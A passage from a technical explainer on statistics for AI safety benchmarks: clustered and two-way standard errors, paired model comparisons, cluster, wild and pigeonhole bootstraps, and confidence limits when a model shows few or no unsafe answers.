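The difference lies mostly in how unequal the clusters are. MacKinnon and colleagues cite simulations in which one cluster holds half of the sample. With 201 clusters, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate had a rate of almost 50%, and adding clusters made them worse. The overall average lies about halfway between the large cluster's average and the average of the rest, so the formula includes only about half of the large cluster's true deviation. The test still uses a t distribution with 200 degrees of freedom. Real data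 can be this unequal. About half of all US incorporations are in Delaware, so a study of company law that clusters by state has one cluster about as large as the other 49 combined.

Very small clusters do little harm, but they shouldn't count towards the number of clusters. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, a sample with 25 large clusters and 15 tiny ones behaves like a sample with 25 clusters, and one with five large clusters and 15 tiny ones effectively has five. A safety benchmark with 200 prompts from each of five templates, plus 15 handwritten prompts, therefore effectively has five clusters, although its author could truthfully report 20 sources.

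Skewed results cause similar problems even when every scenario has the same number of variants. Half of model A's failures come from four scenarios. A second set of 50 scenarios might contain one such scenario or eight. If it contained only one, both the unsafe rate and its estimated standard error would be too low. The problem gets worse as failures become rarer.

Clustered standard errors for comparisons between groups of scenarios can also be unreliable when one group has very few scenarios. If only one of the 50 scenarios concerns weapons, its deviations from the weapons average sum to zero, so the formula assigns no uncertainty to the weapons rate. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that the standard error of such a comparison can easily be too small by a factor of five or more. With three weapons scenarios the problem is milder but still serious, and adding scenarios on other subjects does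 not help. Comparing two wordings that both appear in every scenario is much safer. Pustejovsky and Tipton find that the degrees of freedom in such a balanced comparison equal the number of clusters minus one.

Because the number of clusters can't show whether a correction is needed, Pustejovsky and Tipton endorse using CR2 and Satterthwaite degrees of freedom routinely. MacKinnon and colleagues lean towards the jackknife, which recalculates the score with each cluster left out in turn:

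$$SE_{jackknife}^2=\frac{S-1}{S}\sum_{c}(\bar s_{(-c)}-\bar s)^2$$

Here $\bar s_{(-c)}$ is the unsafe rate without scenario $c$. In their simulations, the jackknife standard error was often more reliable than the alternatives when clusters were very unequal, though it was sometimes too conservative. For an average over equal scenarios, the two methods give identical standard errors. The jackknife also shows which scenarios affect the score most. Leaving out one of model A's four worst scenarios lowers its unsafe rate from 12.0% to 10.7%.

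### Attack templates as a second grouping

In a crossed design that applies the same 20 attack templates to each of 50 scenarios, clustering by scenario misses the correlation between results that share a template. Each scenario's total includes every template once, so a template that works unusually well raises all 50 totals equally and does not increase the spread between them.

Two-way clustering counts the correlation within scenarios and within templates. MacKinnon and colleagues give the variance as

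$$V_{two\text{-}way}=V_{scenario}+V_{template}-V_{intersection}$$

The first two terms are ordinary clustered variances, calculated once with scenarios as clusters and once with templates. Both include the pairs of results that share both a scenario and a template, so the third term, $V_{intersection}$, subtracts those pairs once. If each combination of scenario and template has a single run, $V_{intersection}$ contains only each result paired with itself and equals the naive variance.

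Suppose the running example were crossed, with a correlation of 0.1 between results that share only a template. For model A, the scenario variance is 9.1 squared points, the template variance is 6.2 and the naive variance is 1.1. The two-way variance is 14.2, so the standard error rises from 3.0 to 3.8 points. A weak correlation has this much effect because 50 prompts share each template. It is also prudent to base the multiplier on the smaller number of clusters, which gives 2.09 for 20 templates.

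The extra width is appropriate for a claim about attacks outside the list. An evaluator who only wants to know how a model handles these 20 templates on new scenarios should cluster by scenario alone. SORRY-Bench's five persuasion techniques would be too few to give a useful error bar for a claim about new attacks, whatever the formula.

Clustering on the *combination* of scenario and template is an easy mistake. It treats two results as related only if they share both, so with one run per combination it gives the naive standard error.

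The subtraction can make the estimated two-way variance too small or even negative. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) notes that in large samples the two-way variance should not be smaller than either one-way variance, so an evaluator who gets a smaller figure can use the larger one-way variance instead. The evaluator can also leave out the subtraction, which is slightly cautious. *Clustering with Potential Multidimensionality* (2024) says two-way errors are usually valid, except when neither grouping has an effect of its own and the two matter only in combination. This could happen if templates raised the unsafe rate in some scenarios and lowered it equally in others, so that no template or scenario stood out on average. That seems unlikely for attacks, which designers choose because they tend to work.

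The judge may be the most important grouping. For the safety benchmark AILuminate, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* attributes 43.8% of the variance of the average to the choice among three judge models and another 16.7% to disagreement between judges about particular items. The wording of the judges' instructions accounts for less than 0.5%. Three judges are far too few to treat as clusters. The paper treats the judge as a deliberate choice, so an evaluator could report a separate score for each judge.

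### The difference between two models

Model A's unsafe rate is 12% and model C's is 16%, with naive standard errors of 1.03 and 1.16 points. If the two scores were independent, the variance of their difference would be the sum of their variances, so the standard error of the difference would be 1.55 points. The 4-point gap divided by this error gives z = 2.58, above the usual threshold of 1.96. With a design effect of 8.6 for both models, the standard error of the difference rises to 4.5 points and z falls to 0.88.

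That second figure is too pessimistic if both models answered the same prompts and find the same scenarios hard, because part of the variation between scenarios then cancels:

$$Var(\bar s_C-\bar s_A)=Var(\bar s_C)+Var(\bar s_A)-2\,Cov(\bar s_C,\bar s_A)$$

The covariance is the correlation $r$ between the two scores times their two standard errors. If $r$ = 0.6, the variance in squared points is

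$$8.6\times(1.344+1.056-2\times0.6\times1.159\times1.028)=8.3$$

The standard error is then 2.9 points and z is about 1.4. With the multiplier for 50 scenarios, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.8 to 9.8 points, so the gap is not statistically significant. The correlation would have to reach about 0.81 for the interval to exclude zero.

In practice there is no need to estimate $r$. The evaluator subtracts one model's result from the other's on every prompt and applies the clustered formula to the differences. When scenarios have equal numbers of variants, this amounts to calculating the difference in unsafe rates for each scenario, $d_c$, and the ordinary standard error of the 50 values:

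$$SE_{paired}^2=\frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_c(d_c-\bar d)^2$$

Clustering is still necessary when models are paired by prompt. Pairing removes the difficulty that two models share, but if C is weak on fraud scenarios and A is not, the differences between their scores are still correlated within each fraud scenario. The appropriate correlation for calculating the standard error of a difference from published standard errors is the one between the models' scenario averages. The correlation between their answers to single prompts is usually smaller, because randomness in individual answers lowers it.

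The table compares model A with the others, assuming $r$ = 0.6 and ρ = 0.4 throughout.

| Comparison | Gap (points) | z, naive | z, clustered | z, clustered and paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| A and C | 4 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| A and D | 12 | 7.1 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| A and E | 28 | 15.1 | 5.1 | 7.7 |

Checking whether two models' separate intervals overlap is a weaker test than testing the difference directly. The clustered intervals for A (5.9% to 18.1%) and D (16.0% to 32.0%) overlap, yet the difference between the two models is clear with or without pairing.

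Pairing can also widen an error bar. If two developers each trained their model against the attacks that the other's model falls for, each model could tend to fail on scenarios that the other passes. Their scores would then be negatively correlated, which increases the variance of the difference, and the paired standard error correctly reflects this.

By Miller's formula for planning an evaluation, the running example has far too few scenarios to settle the comparison between A and C. To detect a true difference 80% of the time with a 5% test, the standard error must be at most the difference divided by 2.8. For a difference of 4 points, that is 1.43, about half of the current 2.9, so the benchmark would need around 205 scenarios with 20 variants each. With 50 scenarios, it can reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more. Evaluators who estimate the formula's variances from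 earlier results should draw whole clusters, as Miller advises, because a random selection of prompts loses much of the correlation within clusters.

### What pairing and averaging gain

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compares pairs of models on many tests, mostly in mathematics and programming, using millions of question-level results. It calls Miller's two sources of error prediction noise, which comes from randomness in the answers, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Pairing reduces data noise, and averaging over repeated runs reduces prediction noise.

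The paper illustrates the combined gain with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them.

| Method | Standard error of the difference (points) | Smallest significant difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 | 12 |
| Unpaired, averaged runs | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one run | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged runs | 1–2 | 2–4 |

In another example, the paper compared progress on SWE-bench Verified between two training runs that started from the same model. The unpaired analysis did not detect a difference. Pairing gave z = 1.7, and averaging each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised z to 3.5.

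Averaging over repeated runs should help much less on a safety benchmark built from variants. Suppose randomness in the answers makes up 30% of the variance of a single result for both A and C, and scenarios make up 40%. Removing this randomness with unlimited runs would raise the paired z from about 1.4 to 1.45. Most of the remaining error comes from scenarios on which the two models differ, and more runs can't reduce that. Averaging helps more when the models are nearly the same, as with successive checkpoints, because the same scenarios are then hard for both and most of the error in their difference comes from randomness.

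The paper also gives a rule of thumb that, for tests with one run per question, the paired error of a difference is usually about as large as the error of one model's score. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 if the two models have equal errors. The rule gives z = 1.3 for the comparison between A and C when applied to model A's clustered error of 3.0 points, close to the 1.4 above. This is an extrapolation, because the paper uses only data from tests of correctness and leaves out Miller's adjustment for clusters. Nobody seems to have checked the rule on refusals, where developers' policies could make models differ more than they do on mathematics.

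Miller warns against lowering the temperature to avoid the extra computation of averaging. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across true-or-false questions. At temperature 0 the model always gives its likelier answer, so every chance above one half becomes 1 and every other chance becomes 0. This removes the randomness in its answers but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found a similar pattern on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where most of the noise was prediction noise at temperature 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total hardly changed.

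Separating the two kinds of noise takes care when there are few runs, because even an average over five runs contains some randomness that looks like a real difference between questions. On MATH-500, the paper's estimates of the paired data variance from five runs were typically off by 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Subtracting the expected leftover randomness reduced the error to an acceptable level.

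### Clustering in evaluation software

Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can calculate a clustered standard error for a single score. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, the evaluator records a cluster label with each sample and passes the name of that field to the standard-error metric, for example `stderr(cluster="category")`. Without that argument, Inspect reports the naive standard error. For a benchmark built from scenario variants, the field should identify the scenario, not the category. Clustering by category would give a benchmark with ten categories of harm only ten clusters, and those categories are often a fixed list, not a sample.

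By default, Inspect averages repeated runs of a prompt before it calculates the standard error, so it doesn't count extra runs as extra prompts. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* documents a t interval with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one, and an alternative interval that resamples whole clusters.

The Wilson interval for proportions, which stays between 0% and 100%, also has a clustered version. It divides $\bar s(1-\bar s)$ by the clustered variance to get an effective sample size. For model A, this is about 116, and the resulting interval is roughly 7.2% to 19.4%, compared with 5.9% to 18.1% for the t interval. If a model has no unsafe answers, the clustered variance is zero and Inspect uses the full prompt count instead, which makes the result look far more certain than it is.

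These metrics accept one clustering field and describe one model at a time. For two-way clustering, an evaluator can compute the standard error three times, by scenario, by template and by a field that joins the two, and then combine the squared errors by hand. A paired comparison requires both models' results for each prompt, so outsiders cannot calculate one when a developer publishes only overall scores.

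## Resampling whole scenarios

Calculating a clustered standard error requires a formula for the score in question. Averages have simple formulas, but many other scores have none that is easy to use. For these, an evaluator can use the bootstrap, which estimates the standard error by simulation. Ideally, the evaluator would measure sampling error by commissioning many new benchmarks to the same brief and seeing how much the score varied. The bootstrap imitates this with the existing data. A computer draws items at random from the dataset, with replacement, to make a new dataset of the same size, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the score on the new dataset and repeats the process thousands of times. The standard deviation of the recalculated scores estimates the standard error.

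### Redrawing prompts repeats the mistake

The bootstrap's result depends on which units the computer redraws. If it redraws single prompts, it treats them as independent, as the naive formula does. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) shows that, for an average, this bootstrap gives the naive variance, which is the variance of a single result divided by the number of results. For model A, redrawing the 1,000 prompts therefore gives the same 1.0 percentage point as the naive formula.

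Redraws of individual prompts resemble each other too closely. Each scenario supplies 20 of the 1,000 prompts, so the chance that a redraw misses a given scenario entirely is about two in a billion. Model A's four worst scenarios, which produce half of its failures, therefore appear in practically every redraw in roughly their original proportion. A second benchmark could contain only one such scenario, or eight, and redrawing prompts does not reproduce that variation.

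### The cluster bootstrap

The cluster bootstrap draws scenarios instead:

1. Draw as many scenarios as the benchmark has, at random and with replacement.
2. For each scenario drawn, take all of its results, including every variant, every run and every model. Include them twice if the scenario came up twice.
3. Recalculate each model's score and the difference between each pair of models.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3, typically 10,000 times.
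5. Report the standard deviation of each recalculated score or difference as its standard error, and the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile as its 95% interval.

With 50 scenarios, a typical redraw contains about 32 different ones. Step 2 uses the same scenarios for every model because a scenario that is hard for two models should enter both scores or neither. For the difference between models A and C, shared redraws give a standard error of about 2.9 points. Separate redraws would lose the correlation between the models and give 4.5 points.

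If the score first averages within each scenario, the program has to treat repeated draws of a scenario as separate scenarios. Grouping them by name would merge them, so the scenario would count only once. If the designers fixed the number of scenarios in each category of harm, the program should draw within categories so that every redraw keeps the same mix.

The claim that the error supports depends on what the computer draws. The table uses model A's results from the example, in which 34 scenarios had no failures, 12 had five each and four had 15 each.

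| What the computer redraws | Standard error (points) | Claim it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompts | 1.0 | None, if results cluster by scenario |
| Variants within each of the 50 scenarios | 0.8 | New variants of the same scenarios |
| Whole scenarios | 3.0 | New scenarios |
| Scenarios, then variants within them | 3.1 | New scenarios, with some variance counted twice |

### Why redrawing at every level counts variance twice

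Redrawing at both levels looks more thorough, since scenarios and variants are both samples. But the observed unsafe rate of a scenario already contains the luck of which 20 variants the designers wrote. Redrawing whole scenarios picks up this luck along with the real differences between scenarios. Redrawing the variants as well adds it a second time. If $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance between scenarios and $\sigma_W^2$ the variance within them, the expected variance from redrawing at both levels is approximately

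$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_W^2}{Sm}+\frac{m-1}{m}\cdot\frac{\sigma_W^2}{Sm}$$

for $S$ scenarios with $m$ results each. The first two terms are the correct variance, and the third is the duplicate. For model A it adds only 0.1 points, because most of the error comes from differences between scenarios. It matters much more when results within a cluster have little in common.

The engineering blog of the jobs website Indeed reports a simulation of that case. In it, a classifier with a true accuracy of 70% labelled 200 inputs, usually several times each, and ρ between runs of the same input was only about 0.025. The table compares five ways of redrawing, each over 2,000 simulated evaluations.

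| Method | Runs per input | Coverage | Average width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw inputs | 1 | 96.0% | 12.7 |
| Redraw inputs, keep all runs | 5 | 95.2% | 5.9 |
| Redraw inputs, then runs | 5 | 98.9% | 7.8 |
| Redraw inputs, keep one random run | 5 | 100.0% | 12.7 |
| Redraw inputs, keep the majority answer | 5 | 0.0% | 8.9 |

Redrawing at both levels should make the interval about 1.31 times as wide according to the formula above, which matches the table. Keeping one random run is worse, because the interval then describes a single-run score, while the reported score averages five runs.

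Using the majority answer also fails, because its accuracy differs from that of a single answer. A safety evaluator could easily make this mistake by running each prompt three times and recording the majority verdict. If every run has a 30% chance of being unsafe, the majority verdict is unsafe only 22% of the time. An interval around that 22% is not a reliable estimate of the risk from one answer.

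### Percentile and studentised intervals

The percentile interval in step 5 is easy to compute and can be lopsided when the data are. For model A it runs from about 6.5% to 18.5%, compared with 5.9% to 18.1% for the t interval. Both ends are higher because drawing extra copies of the worst scenarios raises the score more than leaving them out lowers it.

This correction is too small, because it ignores the link, noted earlier, between a low unsafe rate and a low standard error. The studentised interval, also called bootstrap-t, allows for this. In each redraw, the evaluator calculates the clustered standard error as well as the score, and records

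$$t^*=\frac{\bar s^*-\bar s}{SE^*}$$

where the asterisks mark values from the redraw. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of $t^*$ then replace the usual −1.96 and 1.96. For model A they are far from symmetrical, and the interval runs from about 7% to 20%. Its upper end is the more believable one, given how much of model A's score depends on four scenarios.

A third option, the BCa ("bias-corrected and accelerated") interval, adjusts which percentiles the evaluator uses. According to Indeed, it made no measurable difference for accuracy and a small, consistent improvement for Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement that is not a simple average.

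### The wild cluster bootstrap for few scenarios

Redrawing scenarios works poorly when there are few of them. The earlier example with 12 prompts had three scenarios, with unsafe rates of 75%, 25% and 0%. Only 27 draws are possible, and the percentile interval runs from 0% to 75%, which is the range of the observed rates, so even ten thousand repeats cannot widen it. The bootstrap standard error of an average also equals the uncorrected clustered standard error, so it is too small by the same amount. This explains why coverage fell in Qiu's tests as the number of templates or repositories shrank.

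Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, used simulations to test remedies for standard clustered-error tests, which find too many differences when there are between five and thirty clusters. The standard methods gave a false-positive rate of about 10% where it should have been 5%. Studentised versions of the cluster bootstrap brought the rate back to 5%. One of their methods, the wild cluster bootstrap, worked well with as few as five clusters, and economists have used it widely since.

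The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every scenario in every repeat and changes signs at random. To compare two models, the evaluator calculates the difference in their unsafe rates on each scenario. If the models were equally safe on average, and the differences spread evenly around zero, each difference could as easily have had the opposite sign. The computer therefore gives each one a random sign, recalculates the average and its standard error, and checks how often chance signs produce a result as extreme as the real one. (In a regression, the method applies one random sign to all of a cluster's residuals, which are the gaps between the results and the model's predictions.)

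Suppose two models differ by 20, 15, 10, 5, 5 and −5 points on six scenarios. The average difference is 8.3 points with a standard error of 3.6, so z is 2.3, above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. But of the 64 ways to assign signs to the six differences, eight give an average at least as far from zero, so the p-value is 12.5%. The t distribution with five degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 7%, so neither test supports a claim that the models differ.

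With five scenarios there are only 32 sign patterns. The real pattern and the one with every sign flipped are always equally extreme, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/32, or about 6%. Software can use six possible weights instead of two signs, which gives more distinct patterns but doesn't add evidence.

Later work by econometricians found that the method can fail badly when the comparison depends on a few clusters. If three of 50 scenarios concern weapons, a test of whether the weapons rate differs from the rest may find a difference almost never or far too often, depending on whether the simulation assumes no difference. The method is much safer for comparing two models that both answered every scenario.

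### Crossed designs and the pigeonhole bootstrap

When every scenario appears in the same 20 attack templates, resampling only the scenarios leaves the templates fixed. To support a claim about new scenarios and new templates, the evaluator can separately draw 50 scenarios and 20 templates with replacement, then use the result for each scenario-template pair. If a scenario is drawn twice and a template three times, the result for that pair counts six times. Owen calls this the pigeonhole bootstrap.

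It is not exact, and in 2000 the statistician Peter McCullagh proved that no bootstrap for crossed data can be. The true variance of an average over $N$ results is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[a\,\sigma^2_{scenario}+b\,\sigma^2_{template}+\sigma^2_{rest}\right]$$

where the three variances are the one between scenarios, the one between templates and the remaining variance. The factor $a$ is the average number of results from the same scenario as a given result, counting the result itself, and $b$ is the same for templates. In a large table with many gaps, the pigeonhole bootstrap gives approximately

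$$\frac{1}{N}\left[(a+2)\,\sigma^2_{scenario}+(b+2)\,\sigma^2_{template}+3\,\sigma^2_{rest}\right]$$

The procedure counts the remaining variance three times because it adds up the effects of each result's noise on its scenario's average, its template's average and the result itself.

The excess is usually harmless. By Owen's exact formula, in a complete grid of 50 scenarios and 20 templates, the bootstrap leaves the first two parts of the variance almost unchanged and multiplies only the rest by nearly three. With the correlations assumed in the last section, 0.4 within scenarios and 0.1 within templates, the standard error for model A is about 2% above the correct 3.8 points. If scenarios and templates had no effect, the standard error would be about 70% too large. Owen suggests subtracting twice the naive variance, but warns that the result can be negative.

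Owen tried the method on 100 million film ratings from Netflix, where customers and films are the crossed groups. Ratings averaged 0.02 points higher on Sundays than on Tuesdays. In ten redraws, the difference averaged about eight times its standard deviation, so it was very unlikely to be noise. The redraws gave slightly biased averages for single days, but the bias was nearly the same for both days, so it cancelled in the difference. This is another reason to use the same redraws for everything being compared.

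Owen and Eckles (2012), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, extended the approach to more than two crossed factors, such as scenario, template and language. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proved that the pigeonhole bootstrap gives valid intervals for averages and other scores that change smoothly with the data, provided there are many groups of each kind.

### Twenty rental scenarios and 300 conversations

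In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) apply the cluster bootstrap to a test of whether models protect users from rental scams. They wrote 20 scenario families, each describing a fictional home and the organisation that lets it. Each family has five versions, one legitimate and four that each have a different flaw, such as a contact who has no control over the property. Each version comes in a suspicious, a neutral and a professional tone, which makes 20 × 5 × 3 = 300 conversations. Five models read these turn by turn and chose whether to continue, verify, warn or stop.

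Xu and colleagues resampled the families 10,000 times. Each time, they drew 20 families, kept all 15 conversations from each, and used the same draw for every model. GPT-4o intervened in 55.4% of the 240 scam conversations, with an interval from 44.6% to 66.7%. Treating the conversations as independent would narrow the interval to between 49.1% and 61.7%.

For GPT-4.1-mini, clustering made the interval narrower. The model intervened in 50.0% of cases, with an interval from 44.6% to 55.4%, compared with 43.7% to 56.3% from the naive formula. It caught all 60 scams that redirected the user to an unauthorised payment or application channel, but only between 27% and 42% of each other type. The naive formula counts this difference between types as noise, although every family contains the same mix of scams. The intervals for single types also suggest that the model tended to do worse on one type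 in families where it did well on another.

GPT-4o's lead of 5.4 points over GPT-4.1-mini is not statistically significant. The two intervals imply standard errors of about 5.6 and 2.8 points. Even if the models' scores were perfectly correlated, the standard error of the difference would be 2.9 points, so z could not exceed 1.9.

The published intervals also allow an estimate of ρ for variants that differ only in tone. Each family supplies three such conversations for each type of scam. GPT-4o intervened before the risky request in 60% of the cases where the contact lacked authority, with an interval from 38% to 80%, which implies a ρ of about 0.9. Among the 11 combinations of model and scam type with rates between 10% and 90%, ρ is roughly 0.6 to 0.9 in ten and 0.3 in the other. These values are well above the 0.2 to 0.45 estimated earlier for variants that change the facts. The new estimates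 come from only 20 families, and running every model at temperature 0 probably raised them.

Xu and colleagues caution that their intervals describe variation across the families they constructed and are not "population-level deployment guarantees". The paper's smaller test on job offers gave very different results, which resampling the rental scenarios could not have predicted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised a false alarm in 1.7% of legitimate rental conversations, with an interval from 0% to 5%, but in 85% of 20 legitimate job conversations. Qwen2.5-7B intervened in none of the rental scams but in 90% of the job scams.

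Even within rentals, the 20 families may not be independent. They involve only 12 organisations, two of which appear in three families each, and every family leads to the same request to upload documents and pay an application fee. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks for this kind of hidden grouping in a benchmark of 300 matched safe and unsafe situations. It computes its main intervals by resampling matched pairs 100,000 times. It then repeats the analysis using the 43 template families behind the pairs as clusters, and again leaving out each template family in turn. Resampling the 12 organisations would be a similar check for the rental benchmark.

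### An audit that had to repair its own resampling

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, describe what happens when a program separates variants that belong together. They audited five safety benchmarks by editing 200 items from each, with nine edits per item. Some edits changed only the format, some changed only the wording, and others changed the meaning. The main statistic was the average change in score after meaning edits, divided by the larger of the average changes after format edits and after wording edits.

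Their first program resampled the original items and the edited ones independently, so it no longer matched each item's original result with its edited results, which the statistic compares. The corrected program resamples whole items, keeping each original with its nine edits.

It is unclear how much the error mattered. For a model that Li and colleagues later dropped, the faulty method gave an interval 26.4 wide around a ratio of about 9.5. They removed the faulty code before the final analysis, so they can't compare intervals from the two methods on the same data, and they present the case as an argument about method. The widest interval from the repaired method is wider still, from 44.9 to 99.8 around a ratio of 84.9. That ratio's denominator is close to zero, and the interval's upper end is almost at 100, the maximum possible given the floor they set for the denominator.

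BBQ, one of the five benchmarks, takes its questions from 325 templates. The repair draws BBQ items one by one, which keeps each item's edits together but still treats two questions from the same template as independent.

### When the bootstrap adds something

For an average unsafe rate, or a difference between two averages, the cluster bootstrap has little advantage over a clustered standard error. In Indeed's simulation with 200 inputs and five runs each, the bootstrap intervals had 95.2% coverage and the formula-based intervals had 94.7%, with nearly identical widths. Miller and Indeed both consider bootstrapping unnecessary in such cases, but Indeed still prefers it as a default because the same code works when the metric changes. With few scenarios, the formula with CR2 and a t multiplier is the better default, because the percentile bootstrap interval doesn't correct for the standard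 error's downward bias or for the uncertainty in estimating it.

The case for the bootstrap is stronger for ratios. Xu and colleagues report how often a model identified the right flaw when it intervened. GPT-4o intervened in 23 conversations with insufficient verification and identified the right flaw in 12 of them, or 52%. New scenarios would also change the number of interventions, so the bootstrap recalculates both numbers in every redraw. The resulting interval runs from 21% to 88%. Redraws without any intervention have no ratio, and Xu and colleagues leave them out. An evaluator should report the number of excluded redraws if it is large, because the interval describes only the rest.

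Rank correlations have no convenient formula for clustered data either. Chen and colleagues use paired redraws to show that models' sensitivity to safety facts when judging an action correlates more closely with their sensitivity in a restricted choice than with their sensitivity in an open one. The correlations differ by 0.35, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.43.

The bootstrap also works for the median of a finely graded severity score, but not for the median of a score with many ties. Model A's median unsafe rate across scenarios is zero, and it stays zero in about 99% of redraws, so the interval has zero width.

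The any-failure score, a worst-case measure, has one value per scenario, so the standard formula is enough. Redrawing variants within scenarios would bias the score downwards. If only one of 20 variants failed, a redraw would miss that variant 36% of the time, and the scenario would count as safe.

The unsafe rate in the single worst scenario is even harder to estimate this way, because no redraw can contain a scenario worse than the worst one observed. Redrawing tends to overestimate the rate in the worst category. A category often comes out worst partly through bad luck, so the observed maximum is already too high, and the extra randomness from redrawing tends to raise it further. An evaluator with enough scenarios can use half of them to find the worst category and the other half to estimate its rate. Resampling causes similar trouble for the ranks of nearly tied models.

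## When failures are rare or absent

Suppose a sixth model, F, gives no unsafe answers on the benchmark of 50 scenarios with 20 variants each. Strong models often fail in under 1% of runs, so such results are not unusual. Every interval described so far shrinks to a single point, 0%. The naive formula multiplies by the unsafe rate, which is zero. The clustered formula adds up products of deviations from the average, and every deviation is zero. The cluster bootstrap redraws scenarios that contain no failures, so no redraw contains one. Yet if a model fails every variant of 2% of scenarios, there is a 36% chance that a sample of 50 scenarios includes none of them.

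The problem remains when there are only a few failures. If model F failed three variants of one scenario, its unsafe rate would be 0.3%. The clustered t interval would run from −0.3% to 0.9%, and the bootstrap interval from 0% to 0.9%. Both are calculated as if the one failing scenario were typical of all the others the designers could have written.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated tests with 15 to 100 independent items and true pass rates from 2% to 98%. Nominal 95% intervals from both the normal formula and the bootstrap contained the true rate about 83% of the time on average, and only 17% of the time in the worst case.

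### Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals

The normal interval fails because it calculates the standard error from the observed rate. The Wilson interval calculates it from each possible true rate instead. It keeps every true rate $p$ for which the observed rate $\hat p$ lies within $z$ = 1.96 standard errors:

$$(\hat p-p)^2\le z^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

Solving this for $p$ gives the two limits:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

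With no failures, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is $z^2/(n+z^2)$, or 0.38% for 1,000 prompts.

The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer, and its lower limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that number or more. With no failures in $n$ prompts, the upper limit solves $(1-p)^n=0.025$, which gives 0.37% for 1,000 prompts.

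| Unsafe answers out of 1,000 | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Clopper–Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.38% | 0% to 0.37% |
| 1 | −0.10% to 0.30% | 0.02% to 0.56% | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 5 | 0.06% to 0.94% | 0.21% to 1.17% | 0.16% to 1.16% |

Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage for independent prompts but produces wider intervals. In Arawjo's simulations, its coverage averaged 97.6% and never fell below 95%. The Wilson interval averaged 95.3% and fell to 90.8% in the worst case. Arawjo prefers Wilson for independent questions, as do Bowyer and colleagues. The choice hardly affects the upper limit when failures are rare, as the table shows.

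A rate cannot be below zero, so when a test finds no failures, many evaluators report only an upper limit and put the whole 5% error probability on that side. They solve $(1-p)^n=0.05$ for $p$. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ for small rates, so the limit is about $3/n$. This is the rule of three, which Kaur traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 1,000 independent prompts, it gives an upper limit of 0.3%.

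### 0.3% of prompts or 5.8% of scenarios

Model F's 50 scenarios may be independent, although its 1,000 prompts are not. Model F failed none of the scenarios on the any-failure score, so if they are independent, the 95% upper limit on its scenario failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%.

The 0.3% is the upper limit on the share of prompts that draw an unsafe answer, and the 5.8% is the limit on the share of scenarios in which at least one of 20 variants would draw one.

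The unsafe rate cannot exceed the share of scenarios with a failure, so 5.8% is also a valid upper limit for model F's unsafe rate on new scenarios, however strongly the variants are correlated. If all 20 variants of a scenario always fail together, the two rates are equal and 5.8% is the right limit. If variants fail independently and every scenario is equally risky, a 5.8% share of failed scenarios corresponds to an unsafe rate of about 0.3%. Without failures, ρ cannot be estimated, so the result cannot show which case applies.

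The 0.3% upper limit still holds for the average unsafe rate on new variants of the same 50 scenarios, provided the tested variants are independent draws from all possible variants of those scenarios. It holds even when some scenarios are riskier than others.

The choice of unit also matters for GPT-4.1-mini, which missed none of the 60 redirection scams in the rental test. The upper limit on its miss rate is 4.9% if the conversations are treated as independent, but 13.9% if the unit is the 20 families. To bring the limit below 1%, a model would have to pass 299 independent scenarios, the number Kaur calculates for independent prompts.

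### The beta-binomial model

An evaluator who wants a limit between 0.3% and 5.8% has to make an assumption about how risk is spread over scenarios. The beta-binomial model does this with two numbers, the average unsafe rate $\mu$ and a concentration $\phi$, which is high when scenarios are alike. It describes the results as follows:

1. Each scenario $s$ draws its own unsafe rate, $\theta_s$, from a beta distribution with parameters $\mu\phi$ and $(1-\mu)\phi$. The average of these rates is $\mu$.
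2. Each of the scenario's $m$ variants fails with probability $\theta_s$, independently of the others.
3. The evaluator sees only the number of failures in each scenario and uses those counts to estimate $\mu$ and $\phi$.

The variants of a scenario are correlated because they have the same $\theta_s$, and the correlation is $\rho=1/(1+\phi)$. A scenario produces no failures with probability

$$P(0\text{ of }m)=\prod_{j=0}^{m-1}\frac{(1-\mu)\phi+j}{\phi+j}$$

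Raising this to the power of 50 gives the chance of no failures in the whole benchmark. The table shows the value of $\mu$ at which that chance is 5%, which is the upper limit for model F if the evaluator knows ρ.

| Assumed ρ | Upper limit on the unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% |
| 0.1 | 0.55% |
| 0.4 | 1.3% |
| 0.7 | 2.6% |
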